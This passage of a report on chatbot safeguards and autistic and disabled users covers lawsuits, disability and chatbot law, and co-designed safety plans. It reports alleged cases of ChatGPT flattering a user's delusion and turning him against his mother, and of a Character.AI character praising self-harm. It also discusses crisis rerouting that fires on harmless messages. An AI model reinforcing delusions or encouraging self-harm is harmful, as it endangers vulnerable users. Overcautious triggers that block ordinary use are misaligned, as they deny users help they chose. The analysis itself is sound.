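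Its statement is an argument about values. It offers no data on how the children fare and does not discuss rerouting or crisis messages. Still, the statement makes it harder for a company to claim that autistic people want warmer chatbots, or for a campaign to claim that only outsiders worry about dependence.

### Jacob Irwin's lawsuit against OpenAI

The most detailed account of a missing safeguard comes from Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old autistic man from Wisconsin who worked in cybersecurity. *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) sets out his allegations. For about two years he used ChatGPT mainly for code and everyday planning. In the spring of 2025 he began discussing physics with GPT-4o and came to believe he had discovered a way to travel faster than light.

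When he doubted the theory, ChatGPT called his design one of the most robust ever proposed and added, "That's not hype. That's the truth." After a talk with his mother had "grounded" him, it told him that she had looked at him as if he were still 12. Many disabled adults resent being treated like children, and ChatGPT's reply turned that resentment into a reason to ignore his mother's worry.

Over two days in May he sent 1,460 messages, an average of about one every two minutes. A few days later his mother took him to an emergency department, where he entered psychiatric care for mania and psychosis. A psychiatrist later diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". His lawyers say he spent 63 days in hospital between May and August and lost his home. Steakin (2025), in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*,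 reports that he had no previous diagnosis of mental illness.

The lawyers allege that ChatGPT never challenged the physics, suggested professional help or proposed that he use it less. When he returned in late July after about two months away, ChatGPT used its saved memories to flatter him, greeting him as "you glorious maniac". Those memories included warning signs such as a recent depression and the supposed breakthroughs. OpenAI's later safety summaries are meant to make better use of stored context.

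This is one side's account, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. The hospital stays it gives dates for add up to fewer than 60 days, and it gives two different figures for his normal use of ChatGPT. It also relies on a "self-assessment" in which ChatGPT, questioned by his mother, agreed that it had failed him in several ways. If ChatGPT agrees with whatever people say, as the lawyers argue, the self-assessment is weak evidence.

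The quoted messages are stronger evidence. If accurate, they show that ChatGPT repeatedly endorsed an impossible claim from a man who was obviously in trouble. It is harder to establish whether this made him ill. Mania also occurs in people who have never used a chatbot, and it makes people talk more, so the large number of messages may have been partly a symptom. A safeguard can still be at fault for missing an illness that the chatbot didn't cause.

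Autism plays only a small part in the lawyers' argument. They introduce Irwin as autistic but blame the flattery, the memory feature and a rushed release, all of which affected other users too. His case does show how hard it is to tell an intense interest from a delusion. Early on, his questions about string theory gave little cause for alarm, because he was inventive and loved physics. The pattern was much clearer by the time he had gone days without sleep and was writing every two minutes. A system that compared his messages with his own past use might have caught it.

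OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the court filings. It also said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support. Irwin's crisis came before OpenAI introduced rerouting and trained ChatGPT to respond better to signs of psychosis and mania. The safeguards that GPT-4o's defenders resent are partly a response to failures like the one he describes.

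His was one of seven lawsuits that the same lawyers filed together in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that their clients were suing over harm to six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the San Francisco court will handle pretrial steps for the cases together because they raise common questions. Neither order decides whether the allegations are true.

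### Character.AI and newer cases

An earlier case concerns an autistic 17-year-old in Texas. In December 2024, his family and another family sued Google and Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. According to the lawsuit, he became withdrawn and lost weight after he started using the app. One character allegedly told him that self-harm had felt good. When he complained that his parents limited his screen time, a chatbot allegedly expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents.

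Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit but said it aimed to be engaging and safe, and was building a different experience for teenagers. Google said it had never played a role in designing or managing Character.AI's technology. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle lawsuits from families in several states, including Texas, so the claims will not go to trial.

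The allegations differ from Irwin's, in which a chatbot endorsed a belief and a safeguard would have had to recognise that the belief was delusional. If a chatbot speaks approvingly of self-harm to a teenager, a filter could catch that output without knowing anything about the user's mind. Better measurement of autistic people's distress would do little to prevent this kind of failure.

Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI in the summer of 2026 after a suicide attempt. His lawyers claim that he told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication, and that the chatbot used this information to draw him in further during a crisis and encouraged the attempt. They describe the lawsuit as the first to focus on OpenAI's impact on disabled people (So, 2026, *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death*).

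In Yildirim's experiment, a mention of a mental health condition made most models somewhat more cautious. Lines alleges the reverse. Both could be true, since an average over short test prompts is weak evidence of how a chatbot that remembers its user will behave in one long conversation.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair business practices and "negligent undertaking", which means taking on a duty to protect someone and then carrying it out carelessly. None of the claims is for disability discrimination. Lines's lawyers are treating ChatGPT as a dangerous product, so they don't have to show that it treated him worse than it would have treated a non-disabled user.

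### What self-selected accounts can establish

A single accurate transcript is enough to prove that a failure can happen. Unlike an error rate, it can also show how. Irwin's messages suggest that saved memories and flattery need fixing, and the complaints about rerouting suggest that the trigger is so broad that venting about work may set it off. An engineer could work on either problem without waiting for a survey.

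Nobody knows how often such failures happen, because an unknown number of users had no trouble and therefore nothing to report. The missing cases aren't random either, since a person whom a safeguard should have interrupted may not realise that anything is wrong. In May 2025 Irwin would probably have given GPT-4o the highest rating in a survey. Satisfied users aren't necessarily deluded, but their satisfaction can't show that the model is safe for them.

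These accounts also cannot show that autistic people fare worse than others. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists the same kinds of harm across all 12 coordinated cases, including reinforced delusions and encouragement of suicidal thoughts. If 3% of ChatGPT's users were autistic and autism made no difference to the risk, there would still be a 31% chance that at least one of 12 such cases involved an autistic person.

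Some people are missing from all of these sources. Forum posts and online surveys come from people who write fluently and like to discuss AI, and lawsuits come from people with a lawyer and a saved chat log. An autistic person with an intellectual disability who uses a chatbot with a carer's help is unlikely to appear in any of them.

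## What disability law requires of a safety feature

Disability law offers a different kind of claim from the product lawsuits against OpenAI. A disabled person can ask a company to change a rule that works badly for them. The claim can rest on what happened to one user, so the claimant doesn't always need companies' unpublished error rates.

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a chatbot safeguard that misfired on a disabled person, so applying the law here means predicting from general rules. Suppose the woman with the humming light pays for a chatbot because she likes one model's plain, literal style. Whenever she complains about the office, the service passes her message to another model, which offers breathing exercises. After 20 switches in a month, she writes to the company, explains that she is autistic, and asks it to stop switching models. She doesn't object to a banner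 with a helpline number.

### Screening, modification and safety in US law

Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) applies to private businesses that serve the public, such as shops, hotels and theatres. The detailed rules are in *Specific Requirements*, part of the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations.

A business may not use criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people from full and equal enjoyment of a service, unless it needs those criteria to provide the service. A shop that accepts only a driving licence as identification screens out people who can't drive because they are blind. Rerouting less clearly screens anyone out, since the woman still gets an answer. She could reply that the company sold her a choice of models and takes that choice away whenever she writes in her usual way. The rule protects individuals as well as groups,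 so she could rely on her own 20 messages, but she would have to connect them to her autism.

Her request fits better under another rule, which requires a business to make reasonable modifications to its policies when a disabled person needs them to use the service, unless the change would "fundamentally alter the nature" of what it offers.

In the leading example, Casey Martin, a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder in his leg, wanted to ride in a cart during tournaments where players had to walk. The PGA Tour argued that walking tired the players and that fatigue was part of the contest. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled for Martin. The Court found that walking was not essential to golf and that Martin got more tired with a cart than his competitors did on foot, so letting him ride did not defeat the purpose of the rule.

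By the same reasoning, a company that lets users pick a model for most conversations would hardly transform its service by letting this woman keep hers while she complains about a light. Switching off all crisis detection would be a much bigger change. The company's better argument may be that she doesn't need the modification, because the other model also answers her questions. She would then have to show that its answers are of little use to her, perhaps with examples such as her unanswered question about the three tasks.

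If the company had to make the change, it couldn't charge her for it, so it couldn't reserve the setting for a more expensive plan. The regulations don't specify what proof it could demand, but they forbid asking for a doctor's note before selling tickets for accessible seats, or asking for a service animal's certification papers. This suggests that a simple request should be enough here too.

The company would probably defend rerouting as a safety measure. Section 36.301(b) of the regulations allows "legitimate safety requirements that are necessary for safe operation", but a business must base them on "actual risks and not on mere speculation, stereotypes, or generalizations" about disabled people. Corada's *Section 35.130(h) Safety* explains that the Justice Department takes the same view of public bodies.

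ILRU's *Public Accommodations Direct Threat* describes *Matheis v. CSL Plasma*, which a federal appeal court decided in 2019. A plasma donation centre refused anyone who used a service animal to manage anxiety. George Matheis, a retired police officer with post-traumatic stress disorder, had given plasma there about 90 times without trouble before he got a service dog. The court held that such a rule needs evidence of actual risk, which the centre had not supplied.

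The ADA's separate defence for a "direct threat" covers only significant risks to other people, so a company worried that a user might harm herself would have to rely on section 36.301(b).

Suicide among chatbot users is an actual risk, so a company should easily be able to justify having a crisis safeguard. It is harder to show that a trigger as broad as OpenAI's is necessary, because most people who write about an emotional topic are in no danger.

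The company might also cite the higher suicide rate among autistic people. That comes from research, so it isn't a stereotype. But refusing this woman's request because of it would still be deciding on a generalisation about autistic people, which the regulation exists to stop businesses from doing. Her 20 false alarms would be better evidence, much as Matheis's 90 donations were, although they don't prove that the next alarm will be false, since a person's state can change in a week. Her claim is stronger because she would keep the banner.

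The regulation dates from 1991 and leaves two questions open for classifiers. The first is whether a safeguard counts as based on actual risk when only 12% of its flags are correct, as in the worked example. The regulation sets no minimum precision, though a court would probably tolerate a banner more readily than a cut-off conversation. The second is whether a statistical pattern can be a generalisation. The regulation forbids a manager to treat autism as a warning sign out of prejudice. It would be strange if it permitted a classifier that had learned to treat the word "autistic" the same way, but no court appears to have decided the point.

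### Whether the ADA covers a service with no physical place

All of this assumes that Title III applies to chatbots, but whether it does depends on where the user sues. Congress passed the ADA in 1990, before most people had used a website, and its list of covered businesses consists of physical places.

The best-known ruling on websites is *Robles v. Domino's Pizza, LLC* (Justia, 2019). Guillermo Robles, who is blind, could not order a pizza through Domino's website or app. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, let him sue because the website and app connected customers to physical restaurants. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) notes that the court called this connection "critical" to its analysis.

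In the Ninth Circuit, the ADA may not cover a chatbot company that has no physical premises. In *Melissa Earll v. eBay, Inc* (2015), a deaf woman could not register as a seller because eBay's identity check relied on a telephone call. The court held that eBay was not subject to the ADA because its services had no connection to an "actual, physical place", so it never had to consider whether a security check that a deaf person can't complete is fair.

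Other courts disagree. Seyfarth's *Ninth Circuit Hears Arguments* (2015) describes a federal judge in Massachusetts who held that Title III covers Netflix's streaming site even without a physical place. A judge in California had held that it doesn't, so for a time the site's coverage depended on the state. According to the same article, both judges were following appeal-court precedents that weren't about websites, and the one in Massachusetts was a 1994 decision about a health insurance plan.

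The physical-place view has had more support among the appeals courts. BCLP's *California Court Grants Nonsuit in Website Accessibility Trial* (2018) reports that a California judge counted four circuits, the Third, Sixth, Ninth and Eleventh, that limited "public accommodation" to physical structures. The Justice Department could try to settle the matter for websites by regulation, but Palamountain (2026) describes the department's work on a web rule for private businesses as "paused indefinitely".

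The woman's claim would therefore probably fail at the first step in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, but might be heard in Massachusetts. California's civil rights law, the Unruh Act, wouldn't help her much. Without a breach of the ADA, a claimant has to prove intentional discrimination, and a California appeal court held in 2022 that a business's failure to fix a website it knew was inaccessible did not prove intent. A company that ignored her letter could make the same argument. Even if she won under Title III of the ADA, she would get a court order and her lawyer's fees, but no damages.

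### Chatbots from public bodies, and the web rule

A disabled user would be in a stronger legal position if a state university had given her the chatbot. Title II of the ADA covers the services of state and local governments, including public universities, whether or not those services are tied to a physical place. Public bodies also have to make reasonable modifications and base their safety rules on actual risks.

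In 2024 the Justice Department added a rule requiring public bodies' websites and apps to meet version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) at level AA, the middle of three levels. The rule also covers services that a public body provides through a contract or licence, so a public university can't avoid it by buying a chatbot.

The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), issued four days before the first deadline, moved the deadlines for public bodies back by a year.

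| Public body | Original deadline | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Population of 50,000 or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Smaller population, or a special district | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |

The department said it had overestimated both the staff available and the technology. Generative AI, for example, could not yet reliably repair inaccessible documents at scale. The department plans further rulemaking on the rule's content, so the requirements could change before anyone has to meet them. Sims (2026), in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, treats the extra year as a tight timeline and urges governments to look at what they buy. The general duty not to discriminate still applies in the meantime, and it matters more to this woman than the web rule does.

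### What accessibility standards leave out

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) come from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. They require content to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. For a crisis banner, this means the text must stand out from its background, a screen reader must be able to read it aloud, and a person who can't use a mouse must be able to close it. A banner could meet every WCAG requirement and still appear above a message that has nothing to do with a crisis.

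This gap exists because the standard relies on checks of the page itself, such as contrast or keyboard access, which give the same result for every user. Nobody can tell from the page whether a crisis message is warranted, because that depends on whether the particular user is in danger.

WCAG comes close to the problem once, in a criterion that requires that users be able to postpone or suppress interruptions, except in an emergency. A break reminder would seem to fall under it, but the criterion belongs to the highest level, AAA, which the US rule doesn't require. The exception is also a problem, because crisis messages are meant for emergencies and the criterion doesn't cover a system that wrongly detects one.

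W3C's separate guidance on cognitive and learning disabilities, *Making Content Usable* (2021), recommends literal language, few interruptions, help from a human and adjustable settings. A designer who followed it might write "This number connects you to a counsellor by phone" instead of "You don't have to carry this alone", and might let users turn break reminders on or off. The guidance is optional, and it mainly covers how to present messages rather than when to send them.

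### Laws that require safeguards

Disability law may require a company to relax a safeguard, but newer laws require it to have one. Four US states, for example, have such laws for "companion" chatbots. Their definitions differ, and *The Rest of the West*, from the privacy think tank FPF, warns that some general-purpose chatbots could fall within them.

| Law | In force from | Reminder that the chatbot is not human | Who can enforce it |
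|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Every user, at the start and every three hours | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Anyone who would otherwise be misled | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | Anyone who might think it is human | Injured users, $1,000 per violation or actual damages |
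| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Every user, at the start and every three hours | Users, under consumer protection law |

All four also require the operator to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in both adults and children and refer them to crisis services. Nebraska has passed a conversational AI law that takes effect in July 2027, and Tennessee already forbids AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

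Neither California's SB 243 nor New York's law mentions disability. SB 243 requires a referral "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm" (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), but it doesn't explain what to do with an ambiguous sentence like "I cannot do this any more". New York requires "reasonable efforts" at detection and defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, with or without an intent to die (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025). An autistic person who hits their head during a meltdown arguably falls outside that definition, because meltdowns are involuntary, but a classifier is unlikely to make the distinction.

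The penalties encourage caution, because a company may have to pay if it misses a suicidal user but pays nothing under these laws for a needless referral. In the earlier worked example, lowering the threshold enough to halve the misses would raise false alarms from about 1,000 to about 2,500 per 100,000 users. In the group whose harmless messages score higher, the false positive rate would rise from 3.4% to about 7%. A legislature could reasonably accept more false alarms to save lives, but neither law requires anyone to find out which users receive them.

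California's reporting rules won't reveal it either. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. In the example, the operator would report about 1,130 referrals, without showing that only 135 went to people in danger. SB 243 limits the report to the listed items, so a company would have to publish error rates for disabled users elsewhere.

SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Cassidy and colleagues found that a standard questionnaire doesn't measure suicidality in the same way in autistic and non-autistic adults, so a lawyer could argue that a method nobody has tested with autistic people has no evidence base for them. The law doesn't define the phrase, and nobody seems to have tried this argument yet.

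Oregon and Washington add requirements that could affect autistic people in particular. Oregon calls for "additional intervention" if a user keeps expressing distress, without defining the term. Someone who works through a bad day by describing it repeatedly could trigger it. Washington's crisis protocol must also cover eating disorders. FPF warns that this may lead companies to restrict harmless requests about nutrition. Many autistic people eat a narrow range of foods because of texture or smell rather than to lose weight.

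California's second chatbot law, SB 1119, replaces SB 243's rules for children with a much longer set, most of which applies from July 2027. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law, which is popularly called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. By default, a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. The chatbot may not keep a memory of earlier conversations for later use or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support.

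These rules can affect adults too. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company must either determine every user's age or apply the protections to everyone. A disabled adult who can't complete an age check could therefore end up with a one-hour limit and a chatbot that forgets each day what "shutdown" means to them.

Adam's Law makes some allowance for disability. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must assess the risk of several harms before release, including unlawful discrimination. But psychological harm counts only if it would be severe for "a reasonable child", and it isn't clear whether a court would apply that standard with an autistic child in mind when an abrupt cut-off causes a meltdown. The company must also test its safety controls on representative samples of children and parents. A representative sample of 100 children would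 include about three who are autistic, too few to show whether the controls work for them.

None of this prevents the company from granting the woman's request. SB 243 preserves duties under other laws, and neither it nor New York's law requires a company to switch a user to another model. If she expresses suicidal thoughts, the company has to refer her to crisis services, but it can do that with a banner.

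### The Equality Act in the United Kingdom

Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers anyone who provides a service to the public, whether or not they charge, so it doesn't matter whether the service has a physical location. The Act defines disability as a long-term impairment with a substantial effect on everyday activities, a definition that includes many autistic people. It doesn't specify how far it applies to companies abroad, so an American company might dispute a British court's jurisdiction.

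The woman could allege "discrimination arising from disability", which occurs when a company treats someone unfavourably because of something that results from their disability, and can't show that the treatment was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. She needn't show that the company would have treated a non-autistic person better. If her literal style results from autism and triggers the switch, that should be enough, provided a court accepts that being moved to a different model is unfavourable treatment.

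The company has a defence if it didn't know, and couldn't reasonably have known, that she was disabled. Her letter removes that defence for later switches, but the position on earlier ones is less clear. She may have told the chatbot she was autistic, and it may have saved this in its memory. It would be odd for a company to use this memory to personalise her answers and then claim it didn't know she was autistic, but British courts don't seem to have considered what a company knows through its chatbot. Once a company knows about a disability, it can be liable even if it didn't realise that the behaviour resulted from the disability, as the Court of Appeal held in 2018 in the case of a teacher with cystic fibrosis.

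Most of the argument would then be about proportionality. Preventing suicide is a legitimate aim. The court would consider whether rerouting helps to achieve it, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the benefit justifies the effect on her. OpenAI reports that its newer models reply better in conversations about suicide, which supports rerouting when there are signs of danger, but is much weaker support for rerouting a complaint about a desk. A banner or a question about whether she is safe would be less intrusive, and the company would need a good reason to reject both.

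She could also rely on the duty to make reasonable adjustments. If a service provider's practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage (the Act defines "substantial" as more than minor or trivial), the provider must take reasonable steps to avoid it. For services, this duty is anticipatory, so a provider has to consider disabled customers before any of them complains. A company that designed a router without considering how autistic people write may have broken the law before she sent her first message.

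She would still need evidence that the router disadvantages people with her kind of disability, not only her. She could use testimony from experts and other users, and ask the company for the data it holds about her, which might include a record of each switch. If she proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the company has to show that it did not discriminate. Its failure to measure error rates for autistic users might then weaken its defence.

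Fundamental alteration is a limit in Britain, as in the United States, and the Act forbids charging disabled people for adjustments. Unlike Title III, it also lets courts award compensation, including for hurt feelings. A 2017 Supreme Court case concerned Doug Paulley, a wheelchair user who couldn't board a bus because a parent with a pushchair wouldn't leave the wheelchair space. The court ruled that the bus company should have told drivers to do more than make a polite request, but most of the judges refused damages because nobody had established that a firmer request would have worked. The woman should therefore ask for a change that would clearly have helped, such as a setting that keeps her chosen model and leaves the banner on.

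This legal system gives her the best chance of the three, at least if her request is modest. If she asked the company to ignore every sign of danger, it would have a strong case for refusing.

### European Union law

The EU bans disability discrimination at work but has no equivalent general ban for services. Two newer technology laws cover parts of the problem.

The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since 28 June 2025, requires certain products and services to be accessible, including computers, smartphones, e-books, consumer banking, messaging between people and online shopping. Chatbots aren't listed in their own right. The sale of a subscription counts as online shopping, so the woman should be able to sign up and pay without barriers. The rules on accessible identification might also extend to a selfie that proves her age. For listed services, the directive also calls for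 policies and procedures adapted to disabled people's needs. That is closer to what she wants, but she would first have to persuade a court that the conversation itself is covered.

The AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to disability since February 2025. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An unwanted switch of model doesn't fit that description, though it is annoying and perhaps upsetting. The ban is more relevant to a chatbot that uses information about someone's illness to keep them talking during a crisis.

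The AI Act's accessibility duties are narrow as well. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and the notice must meet accessibility requirements. Systems the Act classes as high-risk must themselves be accessible, but the EU has postponed that duty to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A crisis classifier that analyses text is probably not high-risk. The high-risk list includes emotion recognition, but the Act defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice.

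The woman would therefore depend on national law, which varies. Ireland, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their European subsidiaries, requires service providers to accommodate disabled customers who would otherwise find a service impossible or unduly difficult to use. That test is harder to meet than Britain's "more than minor or trivial", and a user who gets an answer from the wrong model might not meet it. EU data protection law, like Britain's, would at least let her ask what the company has recorded about her.

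### The duty to consult disabled people

Article 4 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also requires governments to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, through their representative organisations, when developing laws and policies that affect them. The committee that oversees the convention has explained that these organisations must be led by disabled people themselves, so charities run by parents or professionals may not qualify.

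The UK and the EU have both joined the convention. The United States signed it in 2009 but never ratified it, so the convention did not oblige California or New York to consult autistic people about crisis referrals. American regulations contain only a weaker duty to consult. A business that provides communication aids, such as an interpreter or captions, should consult the disabled person "whenever possible", but the business makes the final decision.

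The convention binds governments, not companies. A British or European ministry drafting a law on chatbot safeguards would have to involve disabled people's organisations, but a company writing its own definition of emotional reliance can leave them out.

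## Designing safeguards with disabled people

A company that invites autistic people to help define emotional reliance still has to decide how much they may change. They can point out confusing wording in a finished crisis banner, but if they join the project a year earlier, they can ask why the banner should appear above a complaint about a desk.

### From consultation to shared decisions

In 1969 the American policy adviser Sherry Arnstein described public participation as a ladder. On the lowest rungs, officials only appear to involve people. Consultation is higher up, but people have no guarantee that officials will act on their opinions. Near the top, members of the public share decisions with officials or make them on their own. A company that surveys autistic users about a safety banner is consulting them. If it gives them votes on when the banner appears, it is sharing the decision,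 as participatory design requires.

Focus groups are good at finding problems that researchers hadn't thought to measure, though they can't show how common those problems are. In 2023 Gadiraju and colleagues held 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot about disability and discussed its answers. Participants rarely found an answer blatantly offensive. More often they recognised subtle stereotypes from their own lives, such as the idea that disabled people exist to inspire others. A filter for insults would probably miss these stereotypes.

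In a co-design workshop, participants change the product itself and explain why. This takes longer, and a design that suits the dozen people in the room may not suit anyone else.

Community annotation turns people's judgements into data that a developer can train on. Phutane and colleagues, who had disabled people score comments for ableism, cite research in which labels from specialised groups of Black or queer raters improved toxicity models. However, annotators can answer only the question on the form. An autistic annotator who has to mark messages as "reliant" or "not reliant" can't record an objection to the category itself.

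In community-led testing, disabled people choose the questions. The GPT-4o survey, for example, asked about rerouting, which the academic studies of autistic users hadn't covered. However, the survey recruited its respondents through a campaign.

Surveys can reach far more people than workshops. *Community Priorities for Preventing Suicide in Autistic People* (Moseley, Procyshyn and colleagues, 2026) reports views on suicide prevention from 3,962 autistic people and 627 people who had supported or lost an autistic person. The researchers had found almost no earlier work that asked autistic people what they need and want.

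### Safety plans adapted with autistic adults

The best-documented attempt to redesign a suicide safeguard with autistic people concerns safety plans rather than software. A safety plan is a short list of steps that a person writes in advance for a suicidal crisis. The original version, by Stanley and Brown, covers warning signs, ways to cope alone, people and places that help, friends or relatives to ask, professionals to contact, and how to make the surroundings safer. *Adapting safety plans for autistic adults with involvement from the autism community* (Goodwin, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which adults who made such plans showed 43% less suicidal behaviour.

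Goodwin's team wrote a first draft with members of the autism community, then discussed it with 15 autistic adults, five family members and ten people who work in support services. Later they interviewed eight autistic adults who had completed a plan and eight people who had helped them. Some of the researchers were autistic, and a committee of autistic adults advised on ethics, documents and how to interpret the findings. Autistica, a UK charity that worked on the project, planned for community members to give feedback at every stage. This is much more involvement than testing a finished product, though the committee advised and did not make decisions.

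| Ordinary safety plan | What autistic adults found difficult | Adapted plan |
|---|---|---|
| Lists "reasons for living" | Can imply that the person has overlooked the good things in their life | Asks "what is important to me?" |
| Leaves blank spaces to fill in | Some couldn't think of answers and felt overwhelmed | Gives examples, and the supporter makes suggestions |
| Relies on words for feelings | Many struggle to identify emotions | Adds a visual scale and optional tools for naming emotions |
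| Suggests company as a way to cope | For some, company makes things worse | Supporters learn not to assume that the person wants company |
| Takes one session | Energy and concentration vary from day to day | Allows several sessions, and steps in any order |

The change to "reasons for living" is important. One participant thought that discussing reasons for living could lead someone to decide to die. Another explained that a suicidal person may already know the reasons and feel doubly disappointed that they don't help. A chatbot that tells a suicidal user how many people love them could have the same effect.

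The adapted plan also records how the person communicates distress, as Rodgers, Goodwin and colleagues (2023) explain in the trial protocol, *Adapted suicide safety plans to address self-harm*.

In *Feasibility and acceptability of autism adapted safety plans*, Rodgers, Cassidy and colleagues (2024) reported a pilot trial with 49 autistic adults who had self-harmed or had suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the previous six months. They randomly assigned 25 people to make a safety plan in addition to their usual care, and 24 to usual care alone. A trained support worker or researcher helped each person in the first group write their plan by telephone or video call. Staff who didn't know who had a plan followed everyone up after one month and six months.

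About 95% of participants stayed to the end. Of the 19 who completed the satisfaction questionnaire, 13 (68%) were satisfied with the plan. Even if the six who didn't complete it were all dissatisfied, just over half the group liked the plan. But only nine of 22 (41%) gave it a passing score for usability. Rodgers and colleagues explain that the usability scale gives higher scores to tools that people can use quickly and alone, whereas these participants wanted help from someone they trusted. That is a fair defence of a plan written with a support worker, but it is less reassuring for a chatbot, because someone who opens one in the middle of the night is usually alone.

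The pilot tested whether a larger trial would be practical, so it can't show whether the plans prevent suicide. Participants rated how likely they would be to act on intense suicidal thoughts. The average rating stayed at 2.95 in the group with plans and rose from 2.88 to 3.00 in the other group. Three people with plans had a serious adverse event, such as an emergency stay in hospital, compared with five without. Chance could easily produce differences this small. *Adapted Safety Plans to Address Self-Harm and Suicide Behaviours in Autistic Adults* (Rodgers, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2025), the project's final report, concludes that a larger trial is possible.

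### What a chatbot could borrow

Participants in Goodwin and colleagues' study advised against writing a plan during a crisis, when autistic adults may lose the ability to express themselves. A chatbot could follow this advice by letting users save a short note on a calm day. The woman with the humming light might write, "'Shutdown' means I go quiet for two hours. If my messages become short and polite, ask whether I am safe." The first sentence could prevent a false positive, and the second could prevent a false negative, since her earlier cry for help was three calm, orderly sentences.

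Participants also wanted plans to describe what is normal for the person, so that a change stands out. A chatbot may find this more useful than a general description of autism. For someone who always writes forty messages about aircraft, another forty would be normal, but four days without sleep would be a change.

When a user can't find words, a chatbot could offer a few possible answers or a scale instead of an open question. It should let the user decline these aids, since participants warned that visual tools can feel patronising. It could also offer a text line before a telephone number, and suggest a quiet room as readily as a call to a friend.

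The person who helps someone write a safety plan is hard to replace with a chatbot, and nobody has shown that a plan written with only a chatbot works. *The effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and experiences of interventions to reduce suicidality*, a review of suicide prevention for autistic people, describes several safety-planning projects. All of them involved professionals or support workers, though one also had a version that people could follow alone, with videos and other materials that autistic people helped develop.

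Such a plan would also contain private information, including the names of friends and how the person might hurt themselves. A company could avoid storing it by linking to Newcastle University's *Autism Adapted Safety Plans*, a page with resources for people completing a plan or helping someone else complete one. The user could keep the plan on paper and copy only a sentence or two into the chatbot.

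### Filters for ableist comments

The case for personal control is stronger for safeguards that protect disabled people from other users. In *Ignorance is not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 disabled social media users and then held eight focus groups with them. Seven participants were autistic and four had ADHD. The researchers showed participants mock-ups of AI filters that would find ableist comments and hide or alter them only for the person using the filter.

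Most participants wanted to choose which types of comment to filter, such as sexual remarks or accusations of faking a disability. A single filter for "ableism" seemed too vague, partly because disabled people disagree about what is ableist. One participant found patronising comments more tiring than open hatred, because he could block hateful people but felt he had to educate patronising ones.

Participants also preferred an on/off switch to a slider. One slider would have removed a random share of ableist posts, which made little sense to people who wanted to avoid harm. Another would have filtered by intensity, and one participant compared this to asking whether someone had been "mildly" punched in the face.

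The mock-ups also showed different ways to present a filtered comment. Most participants favoured a content warning that still let them read the original, though one guessed that she would open about 80% of the hidden comments out of curiosity. Most disliked having AI rewrite an insult in gentler words, which they found dishonest and patronising, especially as everyone else would still see the original.

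Participants doubted that AI could tell hatred from a disabled person's own use of a word like "cripple", so they asked for a list of trusted accounts exempt from the filter, an undo button, and a way to see what the filter had removed. Several also worried about missing a death threat. Heung and colleagues suggest that a filter should notify users of physical threats instead of hiding them.

Participants reacted to drawings and did not use a working filter. The researchers recruited people who had disclosed a disability on social media, and 14 of the 23 were content creators or influencers, who may get more abuse than other users and have more reason to monitor it.

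Some of these ideas would suit a chatbot. It could have, for example, separate switches for break reminders, changes of model and comments about emotional reliance, and a log of when each safeguard was triggered. But someone who turns off every crisis safeguard could lose help that they later need. That is more serious than the main risk of turning off an insult filter, which is reading an insult. A helpline banner should therefore be harder to turn off than a break reminder.

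### How to word a refusal

Wording is easier to change than a classifier, and *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much wording matters. In the experiment, 480 people each rated eight chatbot replies. Each request came with an assigned motive, either harmless or malicious. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a book or as someone looking for ways to offend a particular group.

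The replies followed five styles. "Partial compliance" replies gave general information and seemed cooperative, but left out useful details without saying so. The table shows average ratings (on a scale from 1 to 7) calculated from the published regression results.

| Style of reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
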